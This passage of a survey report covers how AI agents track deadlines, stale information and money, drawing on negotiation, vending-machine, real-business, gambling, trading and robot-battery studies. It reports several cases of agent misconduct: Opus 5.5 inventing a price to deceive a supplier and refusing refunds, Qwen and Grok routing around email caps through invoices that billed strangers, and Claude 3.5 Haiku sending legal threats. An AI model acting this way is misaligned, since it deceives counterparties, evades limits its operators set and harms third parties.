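With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a version of GPT-5.1 tuned for conversation, the first group closed 12 of 300 deals (4%), and the second, which saw the countdown, closed 97 of 300 (32%). The offers were worth about the same in both groups, but the second group accepted them much more often. It still closed only 8% of deals at the shortest deadline.

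The same model reached agreement in 98% to 100% of negotiations when the limit was five to nine messages instead of a length of time, so lack of negotiating skill doesn't explain the failures. Under the time limit, the agents that knew only the total time exchanged an average of 6.7 messages. Five had almost always been enough under the message limit, so these agents exchanged enough messages to settle but did not recognize that they needed to.

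Not knowing how much time is left is only part of the problem. In another condition, each message came with a warning that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency, but no figure for the time remaining. Agents closed more deals with this warning than with the countdown. The warning was there from the first turn, though, so an agent that obeyed it would hurry even with plenty of time left.

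Sehgal and colleagues then tried two other additions to the prompt. One repeated the original time limit at every turn, and the other told the agents to work out the elapsed and remaining time themselves. The table gives the share of deals closed with each addition and in its separate comparison runs.

| Model | Addition | Limit given once | With the addition | With a countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
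| GPT-4.1 | Repeated limit | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Repeated limit | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | Repeated limit | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Own time tracking | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Own time tracking | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | Own time tracking | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

Repeating the limit helped every model less than a countdown did. Asking agents to track time worked very well for one model but slightly hurt another, so developers would have to test it on the model they're using.

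The countdown produced a statistically clear improvement in five of the ten model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost no deals with or without a countdown, so its results can't show whether it tracks time badly or negotiates badly. All the models date from 2025, and the study had no human negotiators for comparison.

### When thinking uses up the time

Reasoning can improve an answer but also delay it past the deadline. With reasoning turned off, the small model Qwen3-8B closed about 31% of deals when it knew only the total time. With reasoning on, it produced about 2,500 tokens of thought before each message, sent about two messages and closed no deals. *Late but Valuable* (2026) reports that in Gaia2, another benchmark, tests with a simulated clock also showed lower scores at higher reasoning effort when a scenario was time-sensitive.

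How much lateness matters depends on the task. A late software fix may still be useful, but *Late but Valuable* points out that a chemical reaction or cell culture keeps changing while a model is thinking. In such experiments, a late answer can waste the sample, the chemicals and instrument time.

Tests against a real clock measure the speed of the service as well as the agent's judgement. *CoworkerBench* (2026) separates the two by simulating a working day. Each call moves the simulated clock forward by a fixed amount of time for thinking, plus any time the agent chooses to wait, so slow servers don't affect the result. An agent that misses a deadline has usually done things in the wrong order or waited at the wrong moment. This kind of test is fairer to slower models, but it can't show whether an agent would meet the same deadline in real use.

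### Information that goes out of date

Time also matters between tasks, because information an agent has already gathered can go out of date. An agent that checked a share price should check it again if the user returns three hours later, but looking up the radius of the Earth a second time would waste time and money.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested this with TicToc, a set of 1,864 conversations covering 76 situations. Each conversation ended with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier result or by calling a tool again. The researchers made three versions, with gaps ranging from seconds to months before the last question, and asked people which response they preferred. They kept the 3,016 cases in which people clearly agreed.

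The score is the average of two shares:

½ × (share of stale cases in which the agent checks again + share of fresh cases in which it does not).

An agent that always checks scores 100% on the first share and 0% on the second, for an average of 50%, the same as random guessing. Without timestamps, the models could not see how long the user had been away, so the best of the 18 scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%.

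The timestamps made most models call tools more often in both kinds of case, so they became more cautious without becoming much better at telling the cases apart. When the researchers stated how much time had passed, most models did not improve and the rest gained at most 4 percentage points, so difficulty with subtraction was not the main cause.

Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the gaps in time were similar. They may have been roughly estimating elapsed time from the length of the conversation. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* reports that models can associate the amount of text with elapsed time, but this association is misleading when a user sends one short message and returns a week later.

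The Qwen3 models often seem to have ignored the time. Fewer than 4% of their written reasoning records contained a timestamp, and at most 16% contained any word about time. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models.

Training worked better. Cheng and colleagues trained five small open models to prefer the responses that people had chosen, and all five improved greatly on situations that were not in the training data. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, so the experiment doesn't show how much training would help larger ones. The timestamps were there before training too, which suggests that the models had done poorly partly because of what they had learned to pay attention to.

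## Businesses and trading accounts run by language models

An agent can earn back money it has spent, unlike time, so a falling balance does not always mean failure. Researchers have given language models simulated shops, real shops and trading accounts to run, and have mostly scored them on how much money they had at the end.

### A simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. They work at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It looks for wholesalers online, orders goods by email and sets prices, and it directs a second agent that fills the machine and collects the cash. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for 10 days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth:

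cash + money still in the machine + unsold stock at its wholesale price.

The table shows some of the results from early 2025. Each model had five runs, and one person played the game once for comparison.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 100% |
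| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Most failures began when a supplier's email gave an expected delivery date and the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived. When this failed, the agent often concluded that something was badly wrong, although it only needed to wait a few hours.

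In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly treated ten days without a sale as failure and announced that it was closing the business. When the daily fee continued, it reported the charges to the FBI as theft. It still had $476. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half its starting money left. Both agents had a tool for checking the balance. Claude 3.5 Haiku did run out of money. It checked for its goods only once, before they had arrived, and then spent weeks sending the supplier legal threats while the fee used up its remaining cash.

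Backlund and Petersson write that every model went bankrupt in some runs, yet the lowest final net worth for any model was $157. Unsold stock counts towards net worth, so a bankrupt agent may have held goods but no cash. The starting balance of $500 covers the $2 daily fee for 250 days, and the longest-lasting model reached day 222, so an agent that bought nothing could not have gone bankrupt by then.

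The researchers also varied the starting cash and the daily fee for GPT-4o mini. It sold much less when it started with $100. With a $5 fee, every run ended before day 100, when $500 would run out without any sales. Removing the fee did not increase sales, because the agent then tended to let days pass without doing anything.

A full context window doesn't explain the decline. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its context window filled up, while Haiku's stopped 24 days before. Across the models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17.

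### Scores in late 2026

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the $500 starting balance and $2 daily fee but runs for a simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A run ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for more than 10 consecutive days. An agent that sells nothing now goes bankrupt, since the fees for a year total $730.

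The second version scores an agent only on its bank balance at the end of the year. Unsold goods add nothing to the score, so the agent has to sell off its stock before then. In the first version, an agent that turned $100 of cash into $100 of stock kept the same score, however unlikely the stock was to sell.

In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gave these averages:

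| Model | Final balance | Multiple of the starting cash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 times |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 11 times |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | 0.07 times |

According to the company, the best models work at a steady rate all year and get good prices from suppliers. Even so, it estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, a figure quoted in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

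Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, came only 12th in a test of running a vending machine for a year. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an agent that placed small orders, missed wholesale discounts and bargained weakly. The agent seems to have spent too little, since it had cash for larger orders. It also recognised the test, recalled details of the original paper and suspected that events such as a supplier's bankruptcy were traps, so its caution may be poor evidence of how it would run a real business.

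The balances leave out the cost of running the models. A year of the simulation cost $810 in model usage for Astra, $476 for Opus 5.5 and $104 for Sol. Astra's usage cost more than its starting cash, so it could have paid its own bill only by using money it earned during the year.

### Ending rich and managing cash

Scoring agents by their final balance ignores how close they came to being shut down. Suppose two agents each finish the year with $8,000, and one never had less than $300 in the bank. The other spent its last dollar on an order of crisps in March and missed the daily fee for nine days. It came within two days of being shut down, and survived because the crisps arrived on the tenth day.

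To tell them apart, an evaluator would need the lowest balance in each run, the number of missed fees and the amount of unsold stock. The first Vending-Bench paper has some evidence of this kind. Only one of the ten runs by its two best models ended with more than $500 in cash. In the run with the highest net worth, Sonnet kept ordering new goods when it could have refilled the machine from its own storeroom. It finished with a lot of stock and a high score, and Backlund and Petersson call this a degree of mismanagement.

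The simulation also requires only a small cash reserve. If the next delivery is a week away, the agent needs $14 to cover the fee until then, less than 3% of its starting cash. It can even spend that $14, because the rules allow ten missed payments. A real shop with rent and wages due that week has much less room for error.

Some of the money also came from deception. Opus 5.5 was paying one supplier $1.35 for a soda but told another that it paid $1.00, and the second supplier matched the invented price. It also refused customers' refund requests. Both tactics raise the final balance but require no skill at dividing money among the business's needs.

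*AutoVend* (2026), a test in which agents run vending machines at several sites, also criticizes relying on final outcomes. It describes newer shop simulations that either trace each gain or loss to a particular action or score several business skills separately. These measures could show whether an agent lost money by ordering too much, pricing too low or forgetting to restock, each of which needs a different fix.

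### Claude's office shop

For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over a messaging service. Its instructions warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. They also told it that the storeroom held about 30 of each product and not to order far more than that.

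One employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a dense and expensive metal, and others made similar requests. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, so it sold them at a loss. The shop's net value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of the cubes.

Claudius also gave discounts to customers who asked and handed out some items free, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius did not take the offer and said only that it would keep the request in mind.

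Claudius kept notes on its balance and expected cash flow, and it reordered popular items in time. It lost money mostly by setting bad prices, which an agent can do even while tracking its balance perfectly. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to agree to requests. The customers were also unusual because they knew it was an AI and tried to make it misbehave.

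Andon Labs then gave Claudius more advanced tools. Models had also improved by the time of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on the second phase, so a better result in that phase could have come from either change or both.

Another trial added a second agent as chief executive. Futurism reports that the two agents ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices with $1,000, and that purchases including a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish led to financial ruin. A language-model supervisor evidently isn't enough to stop such spending, perhaps because customers can persuade it too.

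Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that the company had seven machines in offices, with agents making all the business decisions. The company has since let agents run larger shops, but sales figures from those shops reveal little about spending. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* lists sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor for one agent, Mona, and reports that Mona lost money on an event in exchange for publicity. Without the costs, we can't tell whether the agent made a profit or a heavy loss overall.

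### New businesses with real bank accounts

In 2026, two companies gave agents real money to start or expand a business. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a 24-hour trial in which the agent had $350 and an existing phone app to promote. The agent spent $99.50 on 50 paid testers to raise the number of users, and encouraged them to buy the app. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times and finally made the app free. The trial brought in no new revenue.

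The agent also overlooked the computer's memory, which nobody had given it as a budget. The web browser used up all the memory, and the machine froze for three hours. The company found no sign in the record that the agent had noticed.

In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Together they spent $360 of their $2,100 and earned nothing apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. Running the models cost about $2,800, nearly eight times what the agents spent, so most of the loss did not appear in their bank balances.

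Almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight. The agents underused both time and money, but none found a customer, so spending more might only have increased their losses.

Qwen 3.8 and Grok 4.5 also deliberately worked around a limit. After reaching their caps on sent emails, they issued invoices through a payment company, which emailed the recipients for them. Qwen billed strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered. The company cancelled the invoices and stopped both agents. Both agents had understood the caps, so budget awareness alone would not have kept them within the limits.

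Andon Labs began a larger trial at the end of November, in which three models each started five businesses with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rules and the average losses, and Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the result of each business. Adding revenue to the losses gives a rough figure for spending.

| Model | Average loss per business | Sales in all five | Approximate spending per business |
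|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | 11 | $342 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | 1 | $282 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models, but none ran out of money. The one that came closest to running out was a same-day printing service for funeral programmes, on which Fable seems to have spent about $840 to bring in $338.

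Astra came first because it spent least. An agent that did nothing for 77 hours would have beaten all three. In such a short trial, advertising costs are immediate and there is no time for customers to return, so the ranking favours agents that spend little. Over a year, the same caution could mean seriously underusing the budget. The trial can't show whether Astra was sensibly cautious or underused its budget, because the two models that spent more also lost more.

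### Slot machines and self-chosen bets

In a business it is often unclear whether an agent should have spent money, but in a gamble that loses on average it clearly should not. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 each to play a slot machine that paid three times the bet with a probability of 30%. A $1 bet returns 0.3 × $3 = 90 cents on average, so the best decision is to stop at once.

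Each model played 1,600 games in which every bet was $10 and 1,600 in which it could bet any amount from $5 to $100. Each game ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt.

| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt with chosen bets | Average total staked, $10 bets | Average total staked, chosen bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21.3% | $18 | $128 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.3% | $26 | $82 |
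| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $58 | $177 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $51 | $483 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $90 | $570 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | $38 | $182 |

Part of this difference comes from the size of the bets. At $10 a bet, a player needs at least ten rounds to lose $100, and most models stopped well before that. A player who stakes everything has a 70% chance of losing it in one round. But Llama lost $60 a game on average mainly because it kept betting. That loss is close to the $57 expected from the odds and the total it staked.

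The models also raised their bets after losing. Lee and colleagues measured each bet as a share of the player's balance. A player who bets $10 from $100 and loses has $90 left, so another $10 bet is a slightly larger share. When bets were fixed, the share rose by 10% after a loss for this reason alone. When the models chose their own bets, it rose by 58%, equivalent to a next bet of about $14 in the example above.

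To separate the effect of choosing bets from the effect of their size, the researchers set the same maximum bet for both groups. One group had to bet the maximum every time, while the other could bet any amount up to it. Averaged over three models, the group that could choose still went bankrupt more often, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the maximum.

A further test on Llama narrowed down the cause. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games when every bet was fixed at $70, in 5% when it chose one bet size at the start and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose again each round. With a fixed bet, Llama usually stopped at its first loss, but when it could change the bet, it played about 16 rounds. In a repeat of the comparison, many of the fixed-bet games ended without any bets, so some of the gap reflects whether the model started playing rather than how it reacted to losing.

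A limit on each bet is a poor substitute for a limit on total losses, because an agent that can't lose $100 in one round may still lose that much over ten rounds.

### Whether the prompts invite the risk

The researchers told the models that they were in a casino and tested all 32 combinations of five additions to the prompt. One told the model to maximise its reward, one suggested that a hidden pattern might exist, and one asked it to set its own target. The other two gave the chance of winning and the payout. Only 8 combinations included both of these facts, so in the other 24 a model could not work out from the prompt that bets lost money on average. Suggesting a hidden pattern in a random machine also gives a model a reason to keep playing.

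This objection is partly right. Bankruptcies rose as the researchers added more of these sentences, and explicitly instructing a model to maximise expected value reduced the effect of free betting in every model where this was tried. But the added sentences aren't the whole cause, because Llama went bankrupt more often when it chose its own bets even if the prompt contained none of these sentences.

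Lee and colleagues also ran an investment game in which they told the model all the odds. In each round, the model could take its money and leave or choose among three gambles that each lost 10% on average. It still went bankrupt in about 19% of games, so missing information can't explain every loss.

Asking the model to set its own target raised that figure to about 36%. In nearly half of these games, models raised their targets during play, so the targets didn't work as a stopping rule.

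All six models were small or already becoming outdated by 2026. The experiment is good evidence that some conditions make models bet recklessly, but it is not good evidence of how often a current agent would do so on a normal business task.

### Trading in live markets

Alpha Arena, a contest run by the research company nof1, gave six models $10,000 each in October 2025 and let them trade until 3 November. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, nof1's account of the design, explains that the models traded perpetual futures on cryptocurrencies, contracts that let a trader bet on a coin's price rising or falling without owning the coin. Each model received market figures but no news, and its only goal was to maximise profit.

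The models could use leverage, which means taking a position larger than the money behind it. With tenfold leverage, $1,000 supports a position of $10,000, and a 10% price move against the position loses the whole $1,000. Leverage also increases fees, because the exchange charges them on the whole position. At an illustrative rate of 0.05% per trade, opening and closing this position would cost $10, or 1% of the $1,000, whichever way the price moved.

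The published results differ slightly. The table compares Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* with ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

| Model | Profit or loss, Protos | Profit or loss, ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +$2,232 | +$2,231 |
| DeepSeek | +$489 | +$489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$3,081 | −$4,201 |
| Grok | −$4,531 | −$5,792 |
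| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −$5,671 | −$4,555 |
| GPT-5 | −$6,267 | −$5,874 |

The outlets may have recorded the balances at different times. Four of the six models lost at least 30% of their money within weeks in both sets of figures.

Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, more than an eighth of its starting money, while Claude made only 38 trades. Qwen paid the most in fees, $1,654, and still finished $2,232 ahead, so it must have made nearly $3,900 before fees. According to nof1, trading costs dominated the results in early runs. An agent that ignores small fees can lose a large part of its account to them, even if no single trade is a bad decision.

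In a later season, the models traded US shares instead, under several sets of instructions. One set, called Monk, told them to preserve their capital, set risk thresholds and encouraged them to trade less often. These limits were advisory, so the season could in principle have tested obedience as well as profit by counting how often each model crossed a threshold.

### Returns, drawdowns and limits

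Traders do have measures that go beyond profit. Alpha Arena showed each model its Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment divided by the variability of returns. *When Agents Trade* (2025) introduces Agent Market Arena, which runs several kinds of trading agent on live market data, each with different language models. It reports this ratio along with total return, volatility and maximum drawdown, which is the largest fall from an earlier peak:

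maximum drawdown = largest value of (peak so far − current value) / peak so far.

Suppose an account starts at $10,000, rises to $12,000, falls to $7,800 and ends at $11,000. Its return is 10%, but its maximum drawdown is 35%, a fall of $4,200 from the $12,000 peak. If the owner had told the agent to stop after a 20% fall from the peak, it should have stopped at $9,600. The account fell far below that limit, which the owner could see from the drawdown but not from the return.

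However, a drawdown shows disobedience only if the owner set a limit. An agent that was told to stop at 20% and reached 21% has broken an instruction, even though it lost less than an agent that had no limit and reached 35%. None of these measures tests whether an agent obeys a loss limit or a position limit. A suitable test would give the agent a limit without enforcing it and count the breaches. Cases such as Knight Capital, covered in the section on official investigations, show why a limit on losses can matter more than average returns.

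*LiveTradeBench* (2025) also tests agents on live data, in shares and in a second type of market, and has them manage several assets at once. High scores on ordinary language-model tests did not carry over to trading, so an owner can't infer from a model's general ability that it will handle an account well.

### How much luck can explain

Two of the six models in Alpha Arena ended in profit, which could easily happen by chance. If the models had no skill, if each had a one-in-three chance of ending in profit, and if their results were independent, the chance of at least two winners would be about 65%.

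The accounts weren't independent either. All six traded the same few coins over the same weeks, so one sharp drop in prices could help every model that had bet on a fall and hurt every model that had bet on a rise. A new season in a different market might reverse the ranking.

Profits take a long time to show whether a trader has skill or was lucky. For a trader with a steady Sharpe ratio of *S* a year, the average return after *Y* years is about *S*√*Y* standard errors above zero. A trader with a respectable ratio of 1 would need four years to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. A season lasting a few weeks is very unlikely to be long enough.

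Simulated shops can be run repeatedly to reduce the effect of chance, but five or six runs don't eliminate it. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol on Vending-Bench 2 is $1,087, about the same as the $1,074 margin Andon Labs gives for Astra's score alone. The gap between either of them and Grok 4.3 is far too large to be due to chance.

Records of individual decisions can show more than final balances. Gemini made 238 trades, and an investigator could check, as Lee and colleagues did with bets, whether the position after each losing trade was larger relative to the money left. The trades all come from one market period, but they would give some evidence of whether the agent chased its losses, even if the account ended in profit.

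## Robots that must return before the battery runs out

A robot whose battery dies away from its charger stays there until someone fetches it. To prevent this, commercial robots usually turn back when the battery falls to a fixed level, according to *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions* (Fouad, Varadharajan and Beltrame, 2023). A level of 30%, for example, makes the robot turn back earlier than it needs to when the charger is two metres away, and may be too low when the charger is at the other end of the building.

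A control barrier function accounts for the distance home. Of the methods covered here, it gives the strongest guarantee that a robot will return in time, because engineers can prove that it works if certain assumptions hold.

### How the barrier works

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define the barrier for a robot's battery as

*h* = *E* − *E*_min − ρ(*x*).

*E* is the energy stored in the battery, *E*_min is the reserve the robot should still have when it arrives, and ρ(*x*) (rho) is the energy it needs to reach a charger from its position *x*. Therefore, *h* is the energy the robot can still spend on its task. If *h* is below zero, the robot will use some of its reserve even if it turns back at once. The states in which *h* is zero or more form a feasible region like the one described in the section on theory.

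The software in charge of the task proposes a movement *u*_task, such as a speed and direction. A filter then picks the movement *u* that solves

minimise ‖*u* − *u*_task‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*).

The first part measures how far the chosen movement is from the proposed one. In the second part, d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is a function the engineer chooses that is zero when *h* is zero and increases with *h*. When the robot has plenty of spare energy, *h* may fall quickly, so the filter usually leaves the proposed movement unchanged. As *h* gets smaller, it must fall more slowly, and once it reaches zero it may not fall any further.

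Ames and colleagues prove that if a robot starts with *h* at or above zero and always meets this condition, *h* will never drop below zero. Some earlier versions of the method did not let *h* fall at all, which would have stopped a robot from using even its spare charge. The calculation is also quick. In another application, a small computer on a two-wheeled balancing robot solved a problem of this kind in 0.4 milliseconds on average.

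### A worked example

Suppose a robot's battery drains by 1% of its capacity each second, whether or not the robot is moving. The robot travels at 0.5 metres a second, so each metre takes two seconds and uses 2%. The reserve is 10%. The robot is 10 metres from its charger with 50% charge and is moving away. It needs 20% to get home, so *h* is 50 − 10 − 20 = 20.

Each second, the battery loses 1% and the trip home becomes half a metre longer, which adds another 1% to the energy needed. So *h* falls by 2 a second and reaches zero after 10 seconds.

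| Time | Distance from charger | Charge | Needed to get home | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m | 50% | 20% | 20 |
| 5 s | 12.5 m | 45% | 25% | 10 |
| 10 s (turns back) | 15 m | 40% | 30% | 0 |
| 25 s | 7.5 m | 25% | 15% | 0 |
| 40 s | 0 m | 10% | 0% | 0 |

On the way back, the charge and the energy needed to return fall at the same rate, so *h* stays at zero and the robot arrives with exactly 10%. If it had turned back only when its battery reached a fixed 30%, it would have been 20 metres out and stopped 5 metres short of the charger.

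Turning at the last possible moment corresponds to a very steep α. With the gentler choice α(*h*) = 0.1*h*, the robot starts to slow down immediately. It stops moving away after about 7 seconds, at 11.5 metres, and gets home with 10.4% charge. A smoother turn therefore reduces the robot's range.

Ames and colleagues also prove that if an error pushes a system slightly outside its safe region, the condition brings it back. This requires the system to be able to raise *h*, which the robot in the example can't do until it reaches the charger. Even heading home at full speed only keeps *h* level, so the robot can't make up for wasted energy.

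### Trials with teams of robots

Ames and colleagues demonstrated the method on six small wheeled robots that had to monitor an area for much longer than one charge would last. The robots could neglect monitoring to stay within their energy and collision limits, but they could not relax those limits. The researchers simulated the batteries, so the trial tested the control method but not the prediction of real energy use.

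Notomista and Egerstedt (2019), in *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, measured the charge of real batteries. Persistification is their term for modifying a task so that robots can keep doing it indefinitely. They use a different barrier,

*h* = (*E*_chg − *E*)(*E* − *E*_min),

where *E*_chg is the level of a full charge. This value is positive whenever the charge is between the minimum and full. It doesn't include the distance home. Instead, the robot has a map of where it can gain charge, much like a map of sunlight, and as the battery runs down the filter steers it towards the places with more.

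In this model, a robot's movement affects its charge only by changing the robot's position, so a condition on d*h*/d*t* would not restrict the robot's speed or direction. Notomista and Egerstedt therefore apply the barrier condition twice, first to *h* and then to d*h*/d*t* + γ*h*, where γ is a positive constant. The robot's movement does affect how fast this second quantity changes, and they prove that keeping it at zero or above also keeps *h* at zero or above.

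The proof requires that a suitable movement always exists. If the charging map were flat far from the chargers, it would give the robot no direction to follow, so the designer has to make sure it slopes there.

One way to allow for errors in the energy model is to assume that the battery always drains as fast as it would with the motors at full power. Robots whose trips are planned this way tend to return with charge to spare.

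In the trial, seven robots watched over an area of 4.5 by 3.5 metres with wireless chargers along one edge. Each robot's measured charge stayed between the minimum and maximum throughout. The robots covered the area less well whenever some were charging.

A separate rule made the robots charge fully before leaving the chargers. In a simulation without this rule, the robot returned to them more often and deviated more from its task overall.

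### Finding the way home in an unmapped building

A robot exploring an unfamiliar building doesn't know in advance how much energy the trip home will take from each point. Fouad and colleagues have its mapping software keep calculating a route back to the charger through the parts it has already seen. Leaving out a small correction for the size of the charging area, their barrier is

*h* = energy budget − energy used − (*P*/*v*) · *L*,

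where *L* is the length of the route home, *v* is the planned return speed and *P* is the power the robot uses at that speed. Dividing *P* by *v* gives the energy per metre. A robot that uses 40 watts at 0.5 metres a second, for instance, needs 80 joules for each metre.

A new route can be longer than the old one, which would make *h* drop suddenly. The robot therefore accepts a new route only if the energy condition would still hold. Otherwise it keeps the old route and extends it to its current position. When it has to go home, it stops updating the route and follows it. For wheeled robots, which use more power when they turn, the method sets aside extra energy for each corner. Fouad and colleagues prove that a robot using these rules stays within its budget.

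The method was compared with returning at fixed battery levels in simulated mazes measuring 30 by 30 metres. Each case was simulated 50 times with an energy budget of 12,000 joules.

| Return speed | Fixed return level | Area explored with the barrier instead | Runs over budget with the fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 60% | 20% more | None |
| 0.5 m/s | 50% | 5% more | None |
| 0.5 m/s | 30% | 10% less | Many |
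| 0.1 m/s | 30% | 24% less | Most |

A fixed level of 50% suited the faster robot best, but an operator would have had to find that out by trial and error, and it might not suit another building. The barrier needed no such tuning, though it did need a model of the robot's power use. In the two cases where the robot explored more with a fixed level, it did so partly by using energy it needed for the return.

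Robots using the barrier returned with almost none of their budget left, so even a small error could put them over budget. The paper describes them as staying within budget, but it also says that the fixed levels led to significantly more violations than the barrier, which suggests that the barrier had some too. A proof about a model of a robot does not cover every way the robot differs from the model, even when the robot is simulated.

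Fouad and colleagues also report a run with a real rover, which mapped a set of corridors on a budget of 7,000 joules. It had just used up the budget when it got back to its charging spot. The budget was only part of the battery's charge, so a small overrun would not have stranded the rover.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proofs assume that the robot knows how fast its battery drains, that it can reach a working charger and that it knows where it is. The example shows what happens if one of these is wrong when the robot turns back at 15 metres with 40% charge:

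- If the battery drains at 1.2% a second on the way home, perhaps because the floor slopes upwards, the robot arrives with 4% instead of 10%. At 1.5% a second, it stops 1.7 metres short.
- If someone has closed a door and the detour makes the route 20 metres long, the robot arrives with nothing left.
- If the robot is really 17 metres away, it arrives with 6%.

The reserve can cover any one of the smaller errors, but it may not cover two at once. Ageing batteries and cold weather make the drain harder to predict. Fouad and colleagues found that, with their method, a robot drives home faster if its battery drains somewhat faster than predicted, but has no stable return speed once the excess passes a certain limit. They suggest that robots could learn their power use while operating, which would help in wind or snow.

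Their proofs also assume that obstacles never move, and they leave the problem of several robots sharing one charger to future work. The method requires a place to recharge, and the spacecraft in the section on official investigations had nowhere to refuel when they ran out of propellant.

*Zephyron* (2026) applies a similar reserve rule to a design for a solar-assisted rover. The rover's software predicts the battery's charge at each point in a plan and rejects the plan if a cautious estimate ever falls below the reserve, even if sunlight would later recharge the battery. The safety margin accounts for uncertainty about the weather and the state of the battery. The design also treats waiting as an action that uses energy. If the rover doesn't have enough energy to wait, it has to request a recovery or shut down. The paper illustrates these rules with a constructed example, which is not evidence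 of how well they work in the field.

### The planner on the Perseverance rover

NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars carries its own charger, a nuclear power source that recharges the battery while the rover sleeps. Whenever the rover is awake, it uses more power than the source supplies, so its software uses a prediction of the battery's charge to plan what the rover can do before its next sleep.

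Earlier Mars rovers followed fixed schedules sent from Earth. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) explains that operators deliberately overestimated each activity's duration and energy use to avoid draining the battery. On the Curiosity rover, activities used 28% less than planned on average, so the safety margins led to considerable underuse.

Perseverance has had an onboard planner since October 2023. Operators send a list of activities with priorities, time windows and other conditions. The planner takes the activities in order of priority and places each in the first suitable gap, along with any heating the equipment needs beforehand. According to *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020), it does not schedule an activity that would take the predicted charge below the minimum at any point.

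Suppose a rover's battery is at 70% and must not fall below 40%. A drive that should use 20% fits, but photographs that need another 15% do not, because they would leave 35%. If the drive uses only 12%, the planner can add the photographs and finish at 43%. The planner makes a new schedule when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected, and every hour while the rover is awake.

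The planner never moves an activity it has already placed, even if another arrangement would fit more activities. This keeps the calculation short enough for the rover's 133-megahertz processor, which also runs other tasks.

Both predicted and measured battery charge limit the rover's drives. Waldram (2025) explains in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* that operators must keep the predicted charge at 40% or above when deciding how long a drive may last. The rover often has more power than they expected, so they can allow a longer drive and have it cut short if the measured charge falls too low.

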